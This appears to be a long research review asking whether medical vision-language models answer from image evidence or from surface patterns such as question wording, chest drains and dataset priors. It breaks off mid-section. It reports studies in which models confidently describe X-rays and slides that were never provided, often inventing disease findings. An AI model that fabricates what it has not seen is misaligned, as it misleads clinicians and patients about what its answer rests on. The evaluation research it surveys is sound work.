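# Do medical vision-language models answer from medical knowledge or from surface patterns?

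## What would it mean for a model to answer from medical knowledge?

A medical vision-language model is a program that takes a medical image and some text and produces text in reply. Given a chest X-ray and the question "Is there a pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung), it might return "Yes", often with a sentence or two of explanation. Researchers call this task medical visual question answering, or medical VQA, and use it with X-rays, CT and MRI scans, and microscope slides of tissue.

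A radiologist answers "Yes" because they have found the fluid. A model can give the same correct answer for several other reasons, and a benchmark that only counts correct answers doesn't distinguish between them.

### How the models work

Most current systems have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of vectors, roughly one for each small patch. A projector converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model receives the converted image and the question as a single sequence and writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *LLaVA-Med* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2023) describes an early and much-tested example, with a general-purpose encoder, a one-layer linear projector and a 7-billion-parameter language model. Qwen2.5-VL, a newer general-purpose model that several medical models build on, has the same layout.

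LLaVA-Med was trained in two stages. In the first, which Li and colleagues call concept alignment, the model learned to reproduce the captions of 600,000 figures from biomedical articles, and only the projector's weights were updated. This was meant to bring the image features of, say, a lung cavity close to the words for it. The second stage updated both the projector and the language model, using 60,000 images with several rounds of questions and answers each. GPT-4 had written those conversations from captions and article text, without access to the images. The image encoder stayed frozen in both stages, so training could not restore any detail of an X-ray that the encoder discarded.

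Both stages share one objective. For an image $I$, a question $q$ and a reference answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training lowers

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, q, I).$$

The loss can fall even if the model doesn't use $I$, as long as the words of $q$ make the reference answer likely.

### How researchers score the answers

Researchers report accuracy on closed questions, which have a fixed set of answers, usually yes and no. For open questions, Li and colleagues report recall, the share of the reference answer's tokens that appear in the model's output. In *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*, Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) marked answers by hand and gave half a point for "right lung" where the answer was "right upper lobe". They also tried BLEU, a word-overlap score from machine translation. Answering "no" to every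 closed question scored higher on BLEU than every model they tested.

Five collections recur in this research:

- VQA-RAD, from Lau and colleagues, has 3,515 questions that clinical trainees wrote about 315 radiology images.
- SLAKE has 642 radiology images, over 7,000 question-answer pairs from physicians, and a graph of medical facts for questions that need outside knowledge.
- PathVQA has 32,799 questions on 4,998 pathology images, which He, Zhang and Mou (2020) generated from the captions in textbooks and online libraries.
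- MIMIC-CXR, which Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) released, has 377,110 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and no questions; other groups derive questions from it.
- ReXVQA has about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies, which Pal, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write from the radiology reports.

High accuracy on such a collection is hard to interpret. LLaVA-Med answered 54% of PathVQA's closed questions correctly before training on that dataset and 91% after. It may have improved by learning pathology, or just as easily by learning what PathVQA's questions and answers tend to look like. Li and colleagues themselves note that the test answers in these benchmarks almost always occur in the training data too.

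Accuracy also depends on how many of the right answers are Yes. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on cases where the finding is present and the accuracy on cases where it is absent. A model that always answers Yes gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, which averages to 50%. The correction can be large. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested Google's MedGemma on atelectasis, the partial collapse of a region of lung. MedGemma caught 95% of the cases but also reported atelectasis in 68% of the patients who did not have it, so its balanced accuracy was 63%.

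### Using the image, and using medical concepts

"Answering from medical knowledge" can mean that the answer depends on the image or that it depends on medical concepts, and either can be true without the other. A medical concept groups the cases that a clinician would group. The concept of pneumothorax, for example, covers a collapse of either lung, large or small, in a film from any hospital, whether it is called "pneumothorax" or "collapsed lung".

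A model can answer from medical knowledge without using the image. Suppose it is asked whether an 80-year-old patient with long-standing heart failure has an enlarged heart. Anyone who knows how common enlargement is in such patients would guess Yes without looking at the X-ray. That guess rests on real medical knowledge, but it is wrong when the patient's heart is normal.

Ignoring the image is not always a fault, though. The survey *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021) describes how SLAKE includes questions about what organs do, with a fact graph that records functions such as the heart promoting blood flow. If such a question names the organ, a model doesn't need the image to answer it.

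Kale and Bajwa showed several models 432 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 432 without. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-VL and HuatuoGPT-Vision, answered No to all 864. Their explanations were fluent and anatomically specific, even when they were wrong about the film. One explanation from Qwen2.5-VL described the clear space that a pneumothorax leaves between lung and chest wall, then incorrectly stated that the image contained none. The model could describe the sign, but its answer never varied with the image. These results don't show whether the models' internal activations register the collapse. On the same 432 positive films, MedGemma detected 38% and Lingshu, another medical model, detected 67%, so the films did contain detectable signs.

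The reverse mixture is an image classifier that tracks pixel patterns. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) uses one as a control. It applies a simple statistical model for each finding to the output of a frozen chest X-ray encoder. It receives no question and generates no text, so its answers have to depend on the image. But it was trained only to separate X-rays with a given label from those without it, and it can use any visual difference between the two groups to do so, including differences caused by the scanner.

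A model can also answer from the wording of the question alone. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* that in some chest X-ray datasets, a certain phrasing of the question almost always goes with the answer "yes", and a model can learn that pattern without locating the finding. They call a model visually reliant if its prediction changes when the image is removed or made uninformative. This is a reasonable test of image use, but the pixel-pattern classifier would also pass it, so concept use needs a separate test.

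### One right answer, three routes

A pneumothorax is air that has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall, causing the lung to partly or wholly collapse. On an X-ray, it appears as a thin line, the edge of the lung, separated from the ribs. An untreated pneumothorax can kill within hours. The common treatment is a chest tube, or drain, which lets the air out and is clearly visible on later X-rays.

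Suppose a model receives an X-ray of such a patient with the question "Is there a pneumothorax?" and correctly answers Yes. The model may have recognised the collapsed lung or the tube, or the wording of the question may have made Yes likely whatever the X-ray showed.

Image classifiers have been found to detect pneumothorax better when the film shows a chest drain, the tube used to treat it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the errors of a standard image classifier on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest films. A radiologist noticed that most of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain, and then labelled the whole test set for drains. Drains appeared in 80% of the pneumothorax cases. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive film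 above a random negative one, was 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without, where 0.5 is guessing. The gap was not visible in the overall AUC of 0.87. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) repeated the comparison with a classifier trained on another collection, CheXpert, and found AUCs of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without.

A gap like this doesn't quite prove that the classifier used the drain, because patients who need one may simply have larger collapses, which are easier to spot. Films *without* a pneumothorax are better evidence because they contain no collapse to spot. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) attached readouts to successive layers of MedCLIP, a medical vision-language model. Among films labelled negative, confidence in a pneumothorax was higher where a drain was present. Other hardware can also influence a model's answer. *Visual concept ranking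 uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that "wiring" was one of the top concepts behind a model's sorting of chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. This concept responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

Inferring a pneumothorax from a chest tube is in a way medical knowledge, since a clinician who sees the tube will suspect one too. But the inference has limited value because it finds patients who have already been diagnosed and treated, and fails on those who haven't. Visual grounding, in the sense that matters here, means depending on the evidence in the image that bears on the question, which in this case is the lung. The tube is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without being the medical reason for it.

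A model may even score better on this dataset by using the shortcut than by looking for the pneumothorax itself. Kale and Bajwa note that some ChestX-ray14 films labelled positive were taken after treatment, when the air had been drained but the tube was still in place. On these films, looking for a tube gives the answer marked correct, even though the lung is no longer collapsed. However, a model can recognise a tube without using it to answer. When Kale and Bajwa tested Qwen2.5-VL on 150 positive films, it reported a tube in 53% of them but did not detect a pneumothorax in any.

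The three routes give the same answer on the original question, so we can tell them apart only by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. The table shows what to expect from a model that follows only one route.

| Why the model answered Yes | Question reworded | Image removed | X-ray of a patient without a pneumothorax | Lung edge hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It recognised the collapsed lung | Still Yes | No basis left: a refusal or a default answer | No | No, or a less confident Yes |
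| The wording made Yes likely | May change | Still Yes | Still Yes | Still Yes |
| It recognised the chest tube | Still Yes | No basis left: a refusal or a default answer | No, unless this patient also has a tube | Still Yes, if the tube remains visible |

Each column has a weakness. The "Still Yes" for the collapsed lung under rewording assumes that the model connects both wordings to the same concept. Lau and colleagues had a model that answered "yes" to "Is the heart enlarged?" and "no" to "Is cardiomegaly present?", although cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart. Such a model might still use the image well for one of the two wordings. Consistent answers don't prove that a model uses the image either, because a model that associates an answer with the disease's name, rather than the phrasing around it, would give the same answer under most rewordings.

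Lotfinia and colleagues point out that the result of removing the X-ray depends on what the model answers without one. If its default answer is Yes, the test can't distinguish a model that recognised the collapsed lung from one that followed the wording.

Replacing an X-ray with one that has the opposite label is a better way to detect whether a model is answering from the wording of the question. It can show whether the model is relying on the lung or on the tube only if the experimenter knows which of the substitute patients have tubes.

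The remaining change, hiding the lung edge, is the only one in the table that directly tests whether the answer depends on the lung or the tube. A black rectangle is unusual on an X-ray and might affect the answer wherever it is placed, so Lotfinia and colleagues also black out a region of the same size elsewhere. Real models may also use both the lung edge and the tube. If either is enough for a Yes, hiding only one of them doesn't change the answer.

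### Where the question came from

The concern that models answer from surface patterns predates medical vision-language models. Around 2016, researchers working on visual question answering (VQA) for everyday photographs noticed that systems did suspiciously well while making little use of the image. They use the term "language prior" for the tendency to give a certain answer because of the question's wording, whatever the image shows.

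In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) took questions that occurred with at least 25 different images and counted how often a model's answer stayed the same. One model gave the same answer for at least half the images on 56% of the questions. Newer models, which weighted regions of the image, did so on about 40%. On questions where a model gave the same answer for just over half the images, its accuracy was above its own average. The researchers called this behaviour in some sense correct, since models are trained to capture the statistics of their dataset.

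The statistics came partly from how people had written the questions. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, explain that the writers were looking at the photograph, and people ask whether there is a clock tower in a picture only when there is one. For questions beginning "Do you see a", answering "yes" without looking at the image scored 87%. To correct this, they found a second, similar image with a different answer for each question. The best model they tested fell from 60% to 54% on the balanced set. Training on balanced data brought it back to 59%, though with more images than before.

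Goyal and colleagues argue that removing a language prior requires balancing $P(A \mid Q)$, the distribution of answers given the particular question. Making "yes" and "no" equally common overall, so that $P(A)$ is even, is not enough. The same applies in medicine. VQA-RAD's original questions have 405 answers of "yes" and 406 of "no", but its question writers also had the image in front of them, with a caption that listed findings. Some phrasings could therefore still nearly always go with "yes" and others with "no".

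Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, went further and made the priors misleading. They kept the same kind of images but redistributed the questions so that the common answers in training were no longer common in the test. For example, "white" might be the most common answer to colour questions in training, and "black" in the test. The accuracy of the model that Goyal and colleagues had found to be the best dropped from 60% to 36%, and that of a model that received only the question dropped from 43% to 16%. They traced the failure to models mixing two tasks, recognising what is in the image and identifying which answers are plausible for a question, and designed a model that handles the two in separate components.

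In *Knowing or Guessing?*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that medical models often changed their answers when the researchers reworded a question without changing its meaning. They framed the issue as it is now usually framed, asking whether a model knows the answer or is "merely memorizing response patterns and guessing correctly by chance". They blamed poor alignment of medical concepts, which made equivalent wordings set off different lines of reasoning, and training data that favours cues in a sentence's form (syntactic shortcuts) over its meaning.

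Both causes lie on the language side of the model. They could explain why "Is the heart enlarged?" and "Is cardiomegaly present?" get different answers, but neither shows whether the X-ray affected the answer. A model that replied Yes to every wording for every patient would be consistent, even though its answers didn't depend on the X-ray.

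## Do answers stay the same when the question is reworded?

Suppose a model answers Yes to "Is there a pleural effusion?" and No to "Is there fluid around the lung?" for the same X-ray. The two questions mean the same thing, so one of the answers must be wrong, even if we don't know which. Rewording questions can therefore expose errors without new images or labels.

Researchers call a change of answer after rewording a paraphrase flip. A flip means that at least one of the two answers is wrong. Matching answers can both be wrong, so a model that never flips can have any accuracy. For yes-or-no questions, accuracy limits how often a model can flip. A model that is right on 90% of questions under each of two wordings can flip on at most 20% of them, because each flip includes one wrong answer and only 10% of the answers are wrong under each wording.

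### LLaVA-Med's scores on reworded benchmarks

Jiang and colleagues built a dataset, RoMed, to test whether medical models were guessing. They derived its 144,000 questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA and split them into training and test sets. Each original question has variants that, roughly, swap words (word level), restructure the sentence (sentence level), or ask for the same knowledge in another way (semantic level).

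Three models produced the variants. HuatuoGPT-Vision, a medical vision-language model, wrote a caption for the image. HuatuoGPT-o1, a text-only medical language model, received the caption with the original question and answer and wrote out reasoning that led to the answer. GPT-4o used the caption and this reasoning to write the new questions and an answer to each. Finally, GPT-4o checked whether the new questions drew on the same medical knowledge as the originals and required no additional knowledge.

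Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of LLaVA-Med, built on the small language models StableLM and Phi-2. Both did much worse on the variants.

| Test questions | StableLM, original | StableLM, RoMed | Phi-2, original | Phi-2, RoMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, open (recall, %) | 51.6 | 26.5 | 54.5 | 35.6 |
| VQA-RAD, closed (accuracy, %) | 75.4 | 61.9 | 79.8 | 63.9 |
| SLAKE, open (recall, %) | 82.2 | 52.1 | 82.1 | 60.1 |
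| SLAKE, closed (accuracy, %) | 82.7 | 72.1 | 86.5 | 71.9 |
| PathVQA, open (recall, %) | 33.2 | 22.3 | 34.0 | 19.2 |
| PathVQA, closed (accuracy, %) | 89.5 | 68.4 | 90.4 | 64.1 |

Random guessing scores about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the drops on closed questions are more serious than they look beside the halving of recall on VQA-RAD. On PathVQA, the StableLM version's margin over guessing fell by more than half, from 39.5 points to 18.4.

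RoMed can't quite establish that LLaVA-Med had learned the benchmarks' phrasing instead of the medicine, because GPT-4o rewrote the answers as well as the questions. A model that has learned to give the short answers of VQA-RAD will lose recall against a longer reference answer even if it understands the new question.

A smaller experiment on surgical images avoids this problem. In *When to Trust the Answer*, Carlini, Pierantozzi and colleagues (2025) used a dataset of frames from kidney operation videos that contains only 35 distinct questions. They reworded all 35, checked each rewording by hand, and left the images and answers unchanged. For instance, "Where is clip applier located?" became a question about where the clip applier is "currently positioned within the surgical field".

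Two models trained on the original wording lost about 40% of their BLEU (word-overlap) score when the questions were reworded. PitVQA dropped from 0.836 to 0.474 and SurgicalGPT from 0.620 to 0.373. Qwen2.5-VL, which had no training on this dataset, went from 0.269 to 0.280. It was less stable on ROUGE-L, another overlap score, where it fell from 0.387 to 0.325, but PitVQA fell much further, from 0.784 to 0.468.

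With 35 questions to learn, a model can link the exact wording of each one to a handful of answers, and rewording the question then breaks the link. LLaVA-Med had also trained on the original questions of its benchmarks, so this probably explains part of its drop on RoMed. The training still helped, since even on the reworded questions PitVQA scored well above every model without such training.

### What RoMed's consistency measures capture

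A fall in accuracy doesn't directly say whether a model contradicts itself, so Jiang and colleagues added two measures of consistency. They apply them to clusters, where a cluster is a set of variants of one question. If $x_i$ is the model's result on the $i$-th of $N$ questions in a cluster, $\mu$ the mean of these results and $\sigma$ their standard deviation, then the mean absolute deviation (MAD) and the coefficient of variation (CV) are

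$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |x_i - \mu|, \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu} \times 100\%.$$

To use these formulas, we first have to turn answers such as "yes" into numbers, and the natural choice is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, if a cluster of four questions has the results 1, 1, 1, 0, the mean is 0.75. Three results differ from the mean by 0.25 and one differs by 0.75, so the MAD is $1.5/4 = 0.375$. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.1875} \approx 0.433$, which gives a CV of 57.7%.

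More generally, let $p$ be the share of correct answers in the cluster. A share $p$ of the results then lies $1-p$ from the mean, and a share $1-p$ lies $p$ from it, so

$$\mathrm{MAD} = 2p(1-p), \qquad \mathrm{CV} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \times 100\%.$$

Only $p$ appears on the right. Within a cluster, both measures are just accuracy in another form, and MAD is a lossy form of it. A cluster with one correct answer out of four has the same MAD as a cluster with three, and a model that gets every variant wrong has a MAD of zero, the same as a model that gets every variant right. (The CV for the model that is always wrong is undefined, because it divides by zero.)

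Averaged over many clusters, MAD adds some information beyond accuracy. Two models that each answer half of all questions correctly can have different average MADs. The average is 0 for a model that gets each cluster either entirely right or entirely wrong, and 0.5 for one that gets half of every cluster right. But a model can lower its average MAD by getting either more variants right or more of them wrong, so the accuracy is needed to tell which happened.

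The rewritten answers are a problem for these formulas too. The formulas measure whether the model is correct equally often across variants, not whether it gives the same answer. If one variant asks whether the heart is enlarged and another asks whether its size is normal, a model has to change its answer to be right both times. A model that says Yes to both counts as inconsistent.

The published MADs for the two versions of LLaVA-Med range from 49.0 to 58.6. If these are percentages, the formula can't give a value above 50, because $2p(1-p)$ peaks at 0.5 and partial credit between 0 and 1 doesn't raise that limit. The researchers must have scored or aggregated the answers in a way the formula doesn't express. I would put more weight on RoMed's accuracy figures than on its consistency figures.

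### How often answers flip

*PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) counts how many answers change when questions are paraphrased. The first version of the benchmark had 19,748 questions about chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and from PadChest, a Spanish collection. The revised version adds a third collection, VinDr-CXR, and has 26,850 questions with 92,856 paraphrases. About four fifths of the questions ask whether a finding is present. A GPT-4 model wrote the paraphrases.

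For a model $M$ and a question $q$ with a set of paraphrases $P(q)$, all about the same image, they define

$$\mathrm{Flip}(M,q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M(p) \neq M(q) \text{ for at least one } p \in P(q), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The flip rate is the share of questions whose answer changes when the question is reworded. In the first version of Sadanandan and Behzadan's paper, it ranged from 8% to 58% across six medical models. In the revised version, it ranges from 3% to 37% across nine, and Sadanandan and Behzadan fine-tuned the model with the 3% rate themselves.

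These percentages depend heavily on how flips are counted. On the MIMIC-CXR questions of the first version, MedGemma-4B (the model with 4 billion parameters) flipped on 15.6% of questions, but its answers differed in only 4.8% of individual question-paraphrase pairs. The per-question rate also rose with the number of paraphrases, since each one is another chance to flip. It was 12.4% for questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% for questions with five. If flips occurred independently across pairs, a pair rate of 4.8% would produce flips on about 20% of questions. The actual figure is lower, which suggests that flips are concentrated in certain questions. The revised paper defines flips per question but labels its main results as rates per paraphrase, so its range of 3% to 37% is hard to compare with other papers' results.

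The same model can also look consistent on one dataset and inconsistent on another. MedGemma-4B changed its answer on 42.4% of the PadChest questions when they were reworded. Sadanandan and Behzadan suspect that the gap between datasets comes from differences between American and Spanish patients and imaging practice, but the questions also came from different sources.

A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how close the model was to giving the other one, so Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, also measured the margin, $\log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$. The model answers Yes when the margin is positive and No when it is negative. Across 158 MIMIC-CXR questions, MedGemma-4B flipped its answer on 14.6%, while its margin moved by 1.63 on average. A shift that large multiplies or divides the odds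 of Yes by about five. Rewording therefore also affects many answers whose margins start too far from zero for the answer to flip.

Models also change their answers on mammograms when the question is reworded. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four models to grade mammograms by breast density and by BI-RADS category, the standard scale that guides decisions about further tests or a biopsy. They then replaced specialist words with neutral ones, such as "mammogram" with "image". This is a small change, since the image still shows that it is a mammogram, but it altered 5–22% of BI-RADS answers and 3–38% of density answers, depending on the model.

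Rewording the questions barely affected accuracy, with net changes between −5.4 and +1.8 points. Most of the altered answers went from one wrong BI-RADS category to another. None of the four models beat always choosing the most common category, so the rewording mostly replaced poor guesses with other poor guesses. Shuffling the answer options and adding a few filler options changed far more answers (40–99%).

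*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for multiple-choice questions about pathology slides. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8–23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on the accuracy of any of the four systems. Accuracy doesn't measure this instability, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

These results are hard to reconcile with the collapse that Jiang and colleagues reported. Training on the benchmark's own wording may explain some of the difference, but not all of it. SlideChat, one of the four pathology systems, was trained on question-and-answer data closely related to its test, yet paraphrasing didn't lower its accuracy. Its questions came with answer options, which may have given it a stable cue.

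### Do the paraphrases keep the meaning?

All of this assumes that the reworded question means the same as the original. That assumption is weakest for the kind of rewording that causes most flips. In the first version of PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan sorted paraphrases by type and found the following flip rates.

| Type of rewording | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Negation pattern (how the question frames presence or absence) | 39.4% |
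| Scope or quantity ("any", "significant") | 10.4% |
| Sentence structure | 8.3% |
| Synonyms ("cardiomegaly", "enlarged heart") | 7.7% |
| More or less specific wording | 7.2% |

The benchmark was supposed to exclude rewordings that reverse a question's meaning, such as changing "Is there X?" to "Is X absent?". According to the paper, the rewordings that remained in the negation category were changes like "Is there X?" to "Can X be identified?". The researchers filtered question pairs using a list of words that signal presence or absence and a similarity score. For the score, they turned each question into a vector with BioClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical text, and kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.90.

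The revised version added a language model as a judge, which rejected 93.3% of the negation paraphrases, so two automatic checks of the same sentences disagreed about nearly all of them. If the judge was right, most of the flips in the top row of the table were not errors. The paper still lists 16,714 negation paraphrases in the filtered set, which is hard to reconcile with that rejection rate.

Some of the published examples of equivalent wording are also medically doubtful. One pairs "Does this show atelectasis?" with "Is there evidence of lung collapse?", and another pairs "pneumothorax" with "a collapsed lung". Atelectasis and pneumothorax are different conditions, so for a patient with only a pneumothorax, a careful reader could reasonably answer No to the atelectasis question and Yes to the lung collapse question. A third example pairs cardiomegaly with an enlarged cardiac silhouette,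 but fluid around a normal-sized heart can also enlarge the silhouette.

These studies did little human checking of their reworded questions. Two annotators reviewed 100 pairs to set PSF-Med's similarity threshold, and Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that formal human review would strengthen the benchmark. RoMed uses GPT-4o to check questions that GPT-4o wrote, and its standard, "the same medical knowledge", is looser than requiring the same meaning. Only the set of 35 surgical questions was fully checked by hand.

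Bad paraphrases can't explain all of the flips. If they were the main cause, different models should flip on the same questions, but in PSF-Med the average correlation between two models' flips was only 0.07. Some flips also occur when the two questions plainly mean the same thing. In the companion paper by Sadanandan and Behzadan, MedGemma-4B put the odds of Yes at several thousand to one for "Is there pleural effusion?", but leaned towards No for "Is pleural fluid present?" on the same X-ray. The researchers traced part of this shift to a single feature in the model's internal activations.

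Synonyms caused few flips, while the framing of the question caused many. This seems to count against the explanation from Jiang and colleagues, who blamed poor alignment of medical concepts, because poor alignment ought to cause flips when "cardiomegaly" becomes "enlarged heart". Models also have trouble with negation in answer options. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked which finding was present and included options such as "No consolidation". MedGemma and Qwen2.5-VL chose a negated option on over 62% of these questions, even though a negated option says what is absent.

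A few apparent flips come from the software that reads the answers. When Lotfinia and colleagues tried a terse wording that didn't tell the model to reply in one word, LLaVA-Med gave a readable answer in only 1.5% of 452 cases. Every one was a "No" that the software had taken from a sentence such as "The chest No. is a reference number". With the normal wording, the same model answered "Yes" to everything. Sadanandan and Behzadan exclude answers they can't classify, which removes such misreadings but also removes cases where rewording turned a clear answer into a vague one.

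### Can ignoring the image make answers stable?

Sadanandan and Behzadan argue that when models give stable answers, it tends to be because they rely on the text. They replaced each X-ray with a blank image and measured how often the answer stayed the same, which they call text-only agreement. They also showed the model another patient's X-ray, chosen at random.

| Model | Flip rate | Same answer on a blank image | Answer changed with another patient's X-ray |
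|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

The two MedGemma models fit the argument. The larger one changes its answers half as often when the question is reworded, and it keeps more of its answers when the X-ray is removed. CheXagent, a model built for chest X-rays, doesn't fit because it changes its answers most often but depends on the image less than MedGemma-4B does. One exception among only three models weakens the argument considerably.

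Even the contrast between the MedGemma models is weakly supported. The comparison used 2,499 MIMIC-CXR questions about whether a finding is present, but only 956 questions of that kind remained after later filtering, so many of those compared must have been dropped from the revised benchmark. In the revised version's main results, the order is reversed, and MedGemma-27B flips its answers more than MedGemma-4B. This removes the best example supporting the claim that the steadier model is the one that relies on text.

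Text-only agreement, the share of answers that stay the same when the image is removed, is also a poor measure of whether a model ignores the image. Suppose the right answer is No for 85% of questions, and a reader who interprets every X-ray correctly says No by default when there is no X-ray. That reader never ignores an X-ray, yet would give the same answer with and without it on 85% of questions, the same rate as MedGemma-27B. MedGemma-27B does make mistakes, but it was the most accurate of the three models, at 74.8% against 71.2% for MedGemma-4B.

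A less prominent result in the same paper is evidence against the idea that attention to the image makes a model sensitive to phrasing. Sadanandan and Behzadan also measured how often the models' answers flipped when *every* wording came with a blank image, which should have made the answers steadier if that idea were right. On questions about the presence of a finding, MedGemma-4B flipped on 44.3% with blank images, compared with 18.2% with real ones. MedGemma-27B rose from 9.4% to 15.2%, and CheXagent hardly changed, from 28.1% to 29.3%. For both MedGemma models, the X-ray seems to have kept their answers more consistent, while whatever they rely on without it is itself sensitive to wording.

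The paper's analysis of attention fits this better than it fits a trade-off. Attention weights indicate how strongly a model draws on each part of its input at a given step. In 200 PadChest cases where radiologists had drawn boxes around the finding, the researchers marked the tenth of the image with the highest weights and measured how much of the box it covered. Coverage was 14.2% where the answer was stable and 8.4% where it flipped, so there was less attention to the disease in the cases that flipped.

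That is weak evidence, though. A randomly placed region a tenth the size of the image would cover 10% of a box on average, so both figures are close to chance. Small or faint findings could also lower the overlap and make the answer uncertain, without the low overlap causing the uncertainty. Attention weights also don't reliably show what determined an answer, as Sadanandan and Behzadan themselves point out.

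### Consistent and wrong

Consistent answers don't show that a model has medical knowledge. In a study by Lotfinia and colleagues, all 2,513 of LLaVA-Med's answers to questions about chest X-rays were Yes, and its balanced accuracy on the questions that require the image was exactly 50%. Training can produce the same behaviour. When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B only to give matching answers to paraphrases, it learned to say Yes to every question, and its accuracy fell to chance.

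Constant answers of that sort are easy to catch because they are the same for every question. A model can also give wrong answers that differ between questions but stay the same when each question is reworded. In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026), several language models answered 200 text-only medical exam questions under five styles of prompt. Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option all five times on 77 of the questions. Anyone who reworded one of those questions to check the answer would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

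Answers can be fairly consistent and mostly correct without depending on the image. SlideChat was the most consistent system when Zhang and colleagues reworded questions, although it still changed a quarter of its answers when only the framing sentence varied. In a separate test on 1,227 questions, it answered 74.82% correctly with the pathology slide and 74.41% without it. Qwen2.5-7B, the language model inside SlideChat, scored 43.52% on the same questions before any training on slides, barely above the 40.7% from always choosing the most common letter. SlideChat gained the other 31 or so points from its training data, and almost none of that gain depended on seeing the slide during the test.

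## How well do models score when the image is missing?

Researchers ask a model the same questions with and without the image and compare how many it answers correctly. SlideChat scored nearly the same with and without the slide. Any accuracy above chance without the image must come from the text. The result depends on how researchers leave the image out. Some send a blank picture, and some tell the model that the image is missing. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked about an image without supplying one or mentioning that it was missing, a setup they call mirage mode.

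### Descriptions of images that nobody sent

A model asked about an image it hasn't been given should reply that there is no image. To measure how often models do this, Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open questions, ten in each of 20 categories, from chest X-rays to licence plates. A typical question is "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" They sent each question to the models with no image and no further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether the reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. They counted a reply that did neither as a mirage.

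Seven models released in 2025 were tested without the image, and on average they confidently described it anyway over 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described the missing image 90–100% of the time. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro from Google, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic.

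The invented details can be specific. When asked to identify the tissue on a missing slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and each described microscopic features that fit its answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) gives a similar example in which InternVL3-38B, an open model, named the pituitary gland as the source of a mass whether it received the correct scan, an unrelated image or a blank one.

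The 60% figure depends on the judge. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, reused the judging prompt with a smaller model and compared it with a second judge that had a caption of the image. The second judge classified 136 replies to blank images as acknowledging the problem, but the first counted 33 of them as mirages. Results also depend on how users reach the model. Asadi and colleagues noticed that the companies' chat apps reported missing images more often than the same models did when called directly by software. Adding the words "Number of attachments: 1" to the message removed most of that difference.

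The invented findings are more often disease than normal. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from a missing chest X-ray, brain MRI, heart tracing, pathology slide or photograph of a mole, 200 times each. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but the diseases together outnumbered it, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt probably contributed, since it included a statement that one image was attached and a request for a "final diagnosis", which people seldom ask for when nothing is wrong.

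Ahmed and colleagues explain how ordinary training permits all of this. Let $A$ be the answer, $Q$ the question and $V$ the image. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher training loss than the best possible model that uses it, and the difference is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}^{*} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q).$$

$H$ measures uncertainty about the answer, so the right-hand side is how much the image reveals about the answer once the question is known. If the wording nearly settles the answer, the difference is close to zero and training barely favours a model that uses the image. Every training example includes its image, so the loss never penalises what a model does without one. The researchers suggest that a model fills in a missing image with the one its training data make most likely. Images tend to enter medical collections because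 they show something notable, which would explain why models favour disease in their answers, but this account is an assumption and does not follow from the equation.

### What the mirage score measures

A model that invents an image may still give the right answer. To measure how often, Asadi and colleagues define the mirage score of a model on a benchmark:

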